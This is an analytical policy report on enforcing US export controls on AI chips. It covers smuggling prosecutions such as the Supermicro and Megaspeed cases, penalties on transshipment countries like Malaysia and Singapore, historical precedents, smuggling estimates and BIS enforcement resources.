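Prosecutors claim that three people used Thai firms as the apparent buyers of servers meant for China. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that one of them ordered 750 servers from a Californian manufacturer in October 2023, 600 of which contained a controlled chip. The charges came almost two and a half years after the order.

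The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that two people knowingly shipped chips to China for almost three years through ALX Solutions, a business in El Monte, near Los Angeles. It also says the four defendants in Florida conspired for over two years. If the allegations are true, the threat of 20 years in prison did not deter these people, although nobody can count the people it did deter.

The case involving the server maker Supermicro is far larger than the others. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and director, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The prosecutors allege that the three sold servers through a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China.

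Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment alleges that he had helped stage dummy servers for an American inspector. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the court is due to sentence him in September 2027. That is nearly four years after the scheme allegedly began. The sales manager remains at large.

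Liaw denies the charges, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. In August 2026 it announced that an inquiry led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, though the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policy. A federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission have demanded documents from Supermicro.

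Deterrence depends partly on whether penalties fall on the company or on individuals. Supermicro received the revenue from the servers, but any prison terms would fall on individuals. A fine of twice the value of the alleged sales would be $5 billion, more than any penalty BIS has imposed, but officials could seek such a fine only if they could establish that the company was responsible.

Supermicro's history shows how hard it is to tell what a large company knows. It had already broken export controls in a case involving Iran, as Gerut (2026) recounts in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. In 2024 an internal inquiry into other matters examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the rules. According to the dates in the indictment, the alleged smuggling was going on at the time. An inquiry can unintentionally miss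 a scheme among thousands of orders, which is a reason to be cautious about treating internal reviews as proof that a company did or did not know.

Authorities abroad have also brought cases. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid exports of servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that they include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry is investigating possible false declarations over server purchases. It complains that Supermicro has given it only limited help, but the company says it has been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. A Chinese national also faces charges over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore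 step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

The two US departments claimed in November that monetary penalties in export-control cases had grown 18-fold compared with the Biden administration. It is hard to see how they reached that figure, because Seagate's fine under Biden was $300 million by itself, and the fines BIS has since imposed on Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch total less than $400 million. The departments may have been comparing averages or particular years.

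### The inquiry into Megaspeed

A buyer can face consequences long before any court rules, as happened to Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible chip diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its then chief executive. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

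The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) also reports, but the statement announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over suspected false declarations, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The company says its business is lawful. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a count of all its chips.

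Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records. Seventeen months later, the government had not announced a charge. The request probably changed Nvidia's own legal position, since a supplier that has heard of official suspicions would find it hard to claim ignorance if later shipments were diverted. Investigators can therefore cut off a suspect's supply much faster than a court can punish the suspect, and losing supply hurts even a company with no assets to seize.

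A supplier's refusal to sell is useful against a guilty company, but it is hard on an innocent one because it requires no finding of wrongdoing. A fine follows a finding that BIS has to justify and the company can contest. A refusal is also a weaker barrier than it looks if the buyer can get the same servers from a distributor that is unaware of the problem.

### ZTE and threats that cost too much to carry out

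The denial order is BIS's most powerful penalty, and ZTE is the best-known company to have received one. In a March 2017 settlement, BIS suspended a seven-year order on the condition that ZTE kept to the terms. In April 2018, BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and had paid 35 of them their full bonuses, so it put the order into effect.

ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced it had stopped its main business. President Trump then said he was working with China's president to get the company operating again. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and to place $400 million in escrow, which BIS could claim after a further violation. It also replaced its board and senior managers and accepted compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the order in July, about three months after imposing it. The Senate voted to restore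 the ban, but Congress left that provision out of the final law.

The ban also hurt the United States. American companies that sold ZTE large quantities of parts lost a customer overnight, and the two governments were in the middle of trade negotiations. A company that can foresee such pressures will discount the threat of a ban. For example, it might expect a denial order to cost it $10 billion but see only a 10 percent chance that the government would keep the order in force after catching it. The threat would then deter it no more than a $1 billion fine that was certain to be enforced.

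ZTE was still punished. The second settlement cost more than the first, even without the escrow, and the company's leaders lost their positions. Executives elsewhere could reasonably take the episode as a warning, but it damaged the belief that BIS would let a major company collapse.

The same doubt applies to AI chips, perhaps more strongly. A denial order against a leading American server builder would delay data centers that the US government wants built, and one against Nvidia would halt most of the industry, so the threat is least believable against the companies it would hurt most. BIS can impose such an order on a small trading company with little disruption, but the owners can often escape most of the harm by closing the company and starting another under a new name.

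Threats of penalties short of a total ban are more credible. BIS could bar a builder from exporting to one region for a year, or impose a fine large enough to wipe out several years of profit from the sales. Forcing out the responsible managers, as happened at ZTE, harms customers and suppliers very little.

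## Punishing countries through which chips are diverted

A smuggler can close a trading company in Malaysia and open another under a new name before American officials have collected a fine. The Malaysian government has more power over the owners because it can search warehouses, demand bank records, stop containers at the port and make arrests. If the United States threatens Malaysia's access to AI chips or its exports to American customers, the Malaysian government has a reason to use those powers against resellers the United States cannot reach.

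Policing resellers is worth the trouble to a government if

C < (a − b) × L

A government gains from policing chip diversion if the policing costs less than the resulting reduction in the expected cost of penalties. The cost of policing includes business that moves to countries with weaker controls. Suppose that policing costs $200 million and a serious effort cuts the chance of a penalty from 50 percent to 10 percent. The government gains if the penalty would cost the country more than $500 million. But if the United States would still punish a cooperative government 40 percent of the time, the penalty would have to cost the country more than $2 billion to make policing worthwhile.

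A large penalty therefore does little good if it falls on careful and careless governments alike. The United States has to be able to tell them apart, and governments have to believe that the United States will treat them differently.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known diversion case of the Cold War involved two American allies. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The machines could move the tool or the workpiece on nine axes and shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter.

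The United States and its allies had agreed through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to withhold such machines from the Soviet Union. The sellers evaded this restriction by telling their own governments that the equipment consisted of simpler two-axis models. The propeller machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, and further equipment followed until 1984.

CoCom learned of the sales in December 1985 from a man who had worked for a Japanese trading company involved in the deal. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Japanese police made their first arrests in May 1987, after American officials had pressed the government again.

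In June 1987 the Senate responded by voting 92 to 5 for a measure that would have banned imports from the whole Toshiba group for at least two years. American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against it, and the law that Congress passed in August 1988 was much milder. For three years, it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, with exceptions, and barred the two parent companies only from selling to the US government.

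By then both countries had changed their laws. In September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports of this kind from three years to five, and let the trade ministry ban an offender from exporting for up to three years instead of one. The ministry also hired more licensing staff. Norway passed a new export-control act in December 1987. The American sanctions applied to companies, but they threatened enough trade to make the governments act.

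The case is good evidence that a credible threat can lead an ally to tighten its controls. It is weaker evidence that imposing the penalty helps, because the penalty came after the reforms. Japan and Norway also depended on the United States for their defense and were embarrassed by the affair, so they might have acted without a threat to their trade.

The harm was also disputed. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but critics pointed out that the submarines had begun to improve before the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators reported that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. If so, Japan and Norway were blamed for a wider failure because an informant had exposed their companies.

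### Threats against transshipment countries, 2007 to 2010

Japan and Norway made the goods that their companies sold to the Soviet Union, so the closer precedent for countries that mainly pass goods on is a plan the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in February 2007. BIS proposed a new group of countries called "Destinations of Diversion Concern", which would have faced extra license requirements. It planned to consider how much trade passed through a country, how good its export controls were, and whether its government was willing and able to help stop suspicious shipments. A country could therefore have been put in the group because its export controls were weak, even if its government had no part in diversion.

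BIS named no countries in its proposal, but observers widely understood the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to be the main target because of its trade with Iran. About six months later, the UAE adopted its first comprehensive export-control law. BIS never put the proposal into effect.

Congress tried a similar approach in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, which became law on July 1, 2010. The act required the president to designate a country as a "Destination of Diversion Concern" if its government allowed substantial diversion of sensitive goods to Iran. Exporters would then have needed licenses to send those goods to the country, and officials would have denied applications by default. The president could delay the requirement for a government that was strengthening its export controls.

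Under the act's broad definition, a government "allowed" diversion if it knew, or had reason to know, that people were using its territory for that purpose. This resembles the "reason to know" standard for exporters. Even with such a low standard of proof, no president appears to have designated a country.

Malaysia's parliament passed its own export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act, in the spring of 2010, before the American act passed, so the American act itself was not the cause. The threat of it may still have played a part, because earlier versions of the bill were already before Congress and the 2007 proposal had shown what might happen.

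Both countries also had other reasons to act. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council required all states to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction. The same year, investigators exposed the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had used Dubai as a trading hub and a Malaysian factory to make centrifuge parts. The UAE's quick response in 2007 suggests that the American threat affected at least the timing of its action. For Malaysia, the effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of the other pressures.

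Passing a law was also easier than enforcing it. The UAE did not set up the committee to run its new system until 2009. A government facing a foreign threat can pass a law within months to show good faith, but training inspectors and bringing cases take years and upset local businesses. If the United States withdraws its threat once the law is passed, the government loses much of its reason to enforce it.

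### The warning in the Remote Access Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the summary of the November 2026 rule that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider a range of consequences. The five examples it gives would affect different people.

| Possible consequence | Who would bear it |
|---|---|
| Import restrictions | The country's exporters to the United States, possibly in any industry |
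| New license requirements for AI chips | Chip buyers in the country |
| Lower status under US export controls | Buyers of other controlled goods as well |
| Entity List designations | Foreign companies or individuals involved in evasion |
| Temporary export prohibitions | Foreign companies or individuals involved in evasion |

The rule reserves the Entity List for the companies and people involved, although some summaries give the impression that BIS might put countries on it. Only the first three consequences would therefore punish a country as a whole.

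The week after BIS issued the rule, the United States added Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation, to the Entity List along with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The listing blocks future chip shipments to the group without punishing other buyers in the three countries.

Import restrictions would be the largest change from past practice on chips. They could hurt a country that uses few AI chips but sells a lot to the United States. They would also fall on companies with no part in the chip trade, such as furniture makers and glove manufacturers, which could do nothing about the smuggling except complain to their government.

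BIS has already imposed one of the listed consequences, a license requirement, on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It chose them because it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there, and it did not formally accuse their governments of wrongdoing. According to A&O Shearman, the Commerce Secretary can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

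Public reports support choosing the four Southeast Asian countries better than they support choosing Brazil. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years had involved Southeast Asia. Such reports are an imperfect guide because journalists and investigators find more cases where they look harder, and BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish.

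Restricting whole regions also has a precedent in the chip controls. In October 2023 BIS responded to Chinese purchases through third countries by extending its license requirements to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) recounts. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among them, so companies in Singapore, for example, could still buy AI chips for their own data centers without a license. When BIS restricts countries one group at a time, smugglers can look for a country outside the group. Being able to add countries helps, but officials will normally do so only after they notice that the trade has moved.

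The license requirement could either punish the five governments or give them an incentive to improve their export controls and cooperate on enforcement. BIS considers both when it reviews applications, so a government that improves them may get faster approvals for local buyers. The incentive would be clearer if BIS published the steps that would get a country off the list.

### What Malaysia and Singapore have done

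In July 2025, Malaysia applied its 2010 law to AI chips. The trade ministry announced that companies would need a permit to export, transship or send through Malaysia any high-performance American AI chip, and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. News reports earlier that month had described an American plan to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so Malaysia probably acted partly to prevent those restrictions.

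A permit requirement lets Malaysian customs officers charge someone who moves servers secretly, even if they cannot prove the servers were going to China. But a smuggler who lies about the contents of a container will not apply for a permit, and the requirement does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside Malaysia.

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), which include Nvidia's AI chips (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Officials can compare the two figures. An Nvidia H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 5,000 of them running at full power need 3.5 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If a data center has imported 5,000 H100s but draws only one megawatt, either the chips are mostly idle or some of them are elsewhere.

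The minister also told operators to comply with the new American rule. Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. This investment gives the United States considerable leverage, because the data centers are worth much less without chips. It also gives Malaysia a reason to keep customers, including Chinese ones, and to avoid inspections that might drive them away.

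Singapore has relied more on criminal investigations. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about where servers would end up. The same month, its police and customs began looking into several other companies, including Megaspeed. Singapore has since barred Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, from returning to the country, although the police found insufficient evidence of the suspected offenses.

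Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this after the new rule came out, but promised firm action against businesses that use Singapore to get around those controls or that break Singapore's own laws. He also offered to help American officials carry out checks. In CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*, Singapore's ministries for trade and digital development said they do not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around foreign laws.

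Singapore can prosecute a trader who lies on a declaration or cheats a supplier, but it may have no case against one who tells the truth in Singapore and breaks only American law. For example, it might be unable to prosecute a reseller that openly bought servers and later sold them to a Chinese customer in another country.

The penalty also affects Singapore differently from Malaysia. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips are in use there, according to Head Topics. Wong said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. He thought Singapore could manage a fall in transshipment and was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centers. Restricting the country's chips therefore pressures the government more by threatening its small local supply than by reducing the much larger trade that its companies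 only arrange.

On November 17, a day after BIS announced the rule, Singapore's digital development minister met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. According to the ministry's statement, they acknowledged "the strong track record of cooperation" between the two sides. If BIS agrees with that description, it has restricted a government that was already helping. In that case, b in the earlier calculation would be high, and other governments might conclude that cooperation brings them little benefit.

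Singapore may cooperate fully and still be a place where smugglers can easily set up companies, and a license requirement deals with that risk whoever is at fault. This is a reasonable defense of BIS, but it justifies the requirement as a way to screen shipments in advance rather than as a punishment for the government's conduct.

### Proving that a government is at fault

Trade statistics are poor evidence that a government tolerates diversion. Indonesia's exports of semiconductor devices and circuits rose from $1.5 billion in 2024 to about $4.1 billion in 2025, according to government figures in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. The category includes many products besides AI chips, and a new factory could raise exports as easily as smuggling could. Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the think tank CSIS Indonesia, proposes that the Indonesian government use import data to trace which data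 centers have AI chips and who uses them.

Even individual investigations can be hard to interpret. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation asked Indonesian police to look into suspected smuggling involving Megaspeed. The Straits Times reported that officers had searched the office of the company's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks but no GPUs. According to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), the police acknowledged the request but denied carrying out any searches. It is therefore unclear whether Indonesia helped the American investigation or had still not acted on the request months later, and the two accounts would lead to opposite conclusions about whether it tolerates evasion.

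The law on renting chips to Chinese companies was also unclear until recently. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly doubts BIS's claim that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. It would be unfair to punish Malaysia for tolerating a business that the American government had seemed to permit.

A weaker standard of proof would make the penalty easier to use. BIS could punish a country when its government had reason to know of diversion, as Congress proposed for Iran, or when it failed to meet specific duties such as answering requests within 30 days. The second option is more promising because both governments could see whether the country had complied. A vague standard, such as whether a government tolerates evasion, gives BIS more freedom but makes a careful government less sure that it will escape punishment.

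### Who pays for a country's penalty

Any penalty on a whole country falls mostly on people who have not diverted chips. A university in Thailand has no control over a trading company in Bangkok, yet it has to wait for the same license. Hendrichs expects new projects at companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and says lenders will not provide money without knowing when the chips will arrive.

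Punishing a country works partly by harming honest buyers. If local telecoms companies and universities lose access to chips, they will demand that the government deal with the smugglers. This is more likely to succeed where those buyers are influential. If the main victims are foreign data-center operators, they may build in another country instead. The smugglers can also move, and more easily than a company that has already started building a data center.

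American-owned buyers are exempt from the five-country license requirement if their suppliers report the sales. The exemption protects many legitimate projects, but the requirement still burdens mainly local companies that compete with American cloud providers. A government that sees its own firms lose business to American rivals may suspect that the policy is partly commercial and be less willing to help.

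Targeted penalties avoid much of the harm to uninvolved buyers. The blacklisting of Megaspeed affects its customers and business partners but not a Singaporean hospital's chip supply. But the country's government loses little, and the owners of a small company can start a new one, which leaves the original problem that culprits are hard to reach.

### Allies the United States needs

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the UAE from two groups of countries subject to tighter export controls, for reasons that had little to do with diversion. The agency cited the country's role as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including a military campaign called Operation Epic Fury.

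A country that provides military help can evidently earn better treatment, so it may also expect leniency if smugglers use its ports. However, BIS still requires a license to export AI chips to the UAE unless the deal involves only approved entities, according to Holland & Knight. A limited restriction like this is easier to maintain against an ally than a broad one.

Singapore and Malaysia are valuable partners as well. Singapore hosts visiting American warships, and American chip companies test and package many of their products in Malaysia. Broad restrictions on imports from Malaysia could raise costs for the industry whose technology the controls protect. The Trump administration lifted the ban on ZTE after about three months, and a government that foresees such costs will doubt that the United States would keep this penalty in place either.

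The American government was also divided over how far to go. BIS said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher controls. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had wanted to avoid damaging relations with China, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). Trump was about to attend a summit in China, and one market analyst suggested that the rules could serve as a bargaining chip. Malaysia has less reason to confront its Chinese customers if it thinks Washington may trade the policy away.

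China can also deter countries from cooperating. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that Beijing condemned the rules and indicated it might retaliate. Beijing was objecting to the United States, but a smaller country that closes Chinese-linked companies could fear retaliation too. In the formula, Chinese pressure raises C, so the American penalty has to be larger to have the same effect.

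Punishing countries for diversion also raises a problem of consistency with US export licensing. According to Head Topics, data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved exports differ from smuggling because BIS can choose the chips and set conditions. Still, a Malaysian minister may find it hard to explain to voters why the country should lose investment over a few thousand diverted chips while the United States licenses hundreds of thousands.

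### Acting before the chips are gone

Penalizing a country does not recover chips that have already been diverted. The Soviet Union had been using Toshiba's machines for years when Congress imposed sanctions. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed more than two years into the investigation of the company, and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The blacklisting applies to other suppliers too, but it does not recover any chips that may have gone to China earlier.

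Penalizing a country can still prevent later diversion, particularly if its government expects to host data centers for decades. The penalty is more useful the sooner the United States imposes it. AI chips lose value fast as new generations appear, so a penalty imposed five years after a diversion may protect only chips developed since then.

BIS can respond sooner if it punishes a refusal to cooperate, which it can observe directly, instead of waiting for proof of diversion. It adopted such a policy in October 2022 because the Chinese government had reportedly kept refusing to schedule end-use checks on time, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls On China* (2022). Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) says the policy lets BIS put a company on the Entity List if its government persistently prevents a check. If the government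 blocks a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, which brings milder restrictions, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List.

The threat seems to have worked, at least at first. In December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after the Chinese government let U.S. officials complete their checks. This response is more striking because China is far less friendly to the United States than Malaysia or Singapore. The policy punishes companies for delays they may be unable to prevent, but their government can end the harm by allowing the checks.

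## Finding diverted chips, and the staff and data this takes

A visiting official can discover that a server is missing only if they choose the right building and know which servers should be there. Penalties for diversion depend on such discoveries. Enforcing a cap requires only a running total of what sellers have shipped, which is easier to get but gives less information about where the chips are.

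### Counting sales and tracing chips

To count a shipment toward a cap, BIS needs the chip model, quantity, destination and buyer, all of which the exporter gives in its license application. The seller is usually a large company that keeps careful records to make sure it is paid, and BIS can compare its reports with the chip designer's sales figures.

Even outsiders can make a rough count of AI chips from customs records. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, uses these records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI chips. It also estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. The count is unreliable if exporters misdescribe their goods, and it misses chips that leave the United States without papers.

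Punishing diversion takes a longer chain of discoveries. Officials have to:

1. notice that chips are not where the export papers put them
2. establish that the chips went to an unauthorized user, and are not broken or in storage
3. connect them to a particular sale, for example through serial numbers
4. show who moved them and, for a criminal charge, that the person acted willfully
5. reach someone they can arrest or who can pay.

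A case usually fails if any of its five steps fails. If officials had a 70 percent chance of success at each step, they would complete all five 17 percent of the time.

According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Trade records were enough to establish the import figure, but counting the installed equipment required visits to several data centers. The gap of about 50,000 does not show where the remaining chips are, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

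Inspectors can check a random sample of the servers at a site instead of every one. If a tenth of the servers are missing and an inspector asks to see 22 serial numbers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent. This works only if the inspector has a reliable list, the operator cannot bring servers back for the visit, and the machines on display are genuine. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case would have defeated a check that did not verify that the machines were genuine.

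### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody has counted the AI chips that smugglers have taken to China. The published figures come from models that extrapolate from known cases and interviews with sellers.

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order large quantities and send on a portion. The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, in which they gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, a range of plausible values and drew from those ranges many times to estimate the total.

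CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. That is the same order of magnitude as the model's result, but sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's estimate is larger and covers a longer period. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI reached it by combining two calculations:

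- The diversion calculation starts with chips named in indictments and news reports, discounts allegations that may be false, and scales up for cases nobody has found. Its median is about 530,000.
- The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, then adds chips that buyers smuggle in without a middleman. Its median is about 700,000.

For example, 75 sellers handling 2,000 chips each would account for 150,000 chips a year. If 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, about 183,000 chips would be smuggled a year in total. This figure is very uncertain because Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 ranges from 38 to 150 sellers, and the largest sellers in its model handle dozens of times as many chips as the smallest.

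Epoch AI compares its figures with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The brackets show 90 percent ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
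| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took parts of its resale calculation from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions could therefore affect all three. Much of the gap in H100-equivalents comes from different assumptions about which chips are smuggled. Epoch AI assumes more of Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s in 2025.

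Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, which may be why importers there declare shipments that exporters in Malaysia hide. But the gap could also arise because the two countries classify goods differently, or because China counts servers assembled in Malaysia as imports from Malaysia even when they are shipped through another country.

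### Why the detection rate is so uncertain

We can estimate the share of diverted chips that officials detect by dividing the number named in prosecutions by the estimated total diverted, but the result depends heavily on which cases we count.

Epoch AI's list of known diversion totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but it includes press reports about people and companies that have not been charged. Megaspeed alone accounts for about 111,000. The four American prosecutions on the list account for about 144,500: Supermicro (141,000), Hao Global (1,776), ALX Solutions (1,600) and the front company in Florida (126).

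| Chips counted as detected | H100-equivalents | Share of 660,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases on Epoch AI's list | 282,000 | 43% |
| American prosecutions | 144,500 | 22% |
| The same, with only the Supermicro servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China | 32,000 | 5% |
| American prosecutions without Supermicro | 3,500 | 0.5% |

The third row is based on the Supermicro indictment, which covers $2.5 billion in servers but explicitly claims that $510 million worth reached China. The calculation assumes the same mix of chips in both amounts. Other passages in the indictment suggest that most of the servers went to China, so 5 percent is probably too low.

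Before prosecutors brought the Supermicro case, the same method would have suggested that almost all smugglers escaped. That one case raised the rate from below 1 percent to 22 percent, and another of that size could double it. The rate also depends on the total, which is uncertain. The 144,500 H100-equivalents are half of Epoch AI's low estimate but 9 percent of its high one.

The calculation is also partly circular. To estimate how many chips went undetected, Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate, so dividing known cases by the resulting total partly reproduces that rate. It set the median at about 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

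Resellers weigh the profit against the chance of punishment, which can be lower than even an accurate detection rate. Officials often learn about old shipments when they catch a repeat offender, long after the chips have gone. Epoch AI distinguishes detecting a shipment from intercepting it. In the earlier example, a 14 percent chance of being caught was enough to deter a reseller at a 50 percent markup, but that assumed officials also seized the chips and collected the fine. A 22 percent detection rate could therefore still be too low to deter.

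### What BIS has to work with

BIS's total budget was about $191 million in 2025. The House Appropriations Committee lists $235 million for fiscal 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the agency has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Most of the increase would go to enforcement.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
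|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | Not given | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | About 12 | 25 | 65 |

The 2025 enforcement budget comes from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), and most later figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than BIS spent enforcing all its controls in 2025.

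The number of officials abroad has roughly doubled in a year. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12 for June 2025, and Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) gives 11 for that year. Both figures cover only export control officers, who carry out most end-use checks, so Kessler's 25 "enforcement officials" may include other staff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Twelve export control officers carried out about 88 percent of all the checks, or roughly 135 each. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and BIS does not say how many involved AI chips.

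The annual report also explains the government's claim that export penalties had grown 18-fold. It compares about $324 million in 2025 with $16 million in 2024, a year without a settlement like Seagate's.

More officers will help only if BIS sends them to the right places and acts on what they find. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. BIS specialists chose targets by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. One specialist searched the past 12 months of shipments, another searched the past five years, and none had formally assessed the risks in their region. Of 676 checks over two years, officers rated 544 favorable and 38 unfavorable. They could not complete the other 94, in some cases because they could not find the buyer.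 The audit also noted that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case.

A second review, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at China and Hong Kong. In fiscal 2024, BIS made 174 checks there, or one for roughly every 10,000 of the about 1.8 million shipments companies sent. Most of those shipments were probably harmless, so BIS has no reason to inspect a large share, but its handling of the checks is more worrying. Of the 642 checks BIS had selected over five years, 99 were still open in its computer system, and officers had never carried out 23 of these. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on an internal watch list.

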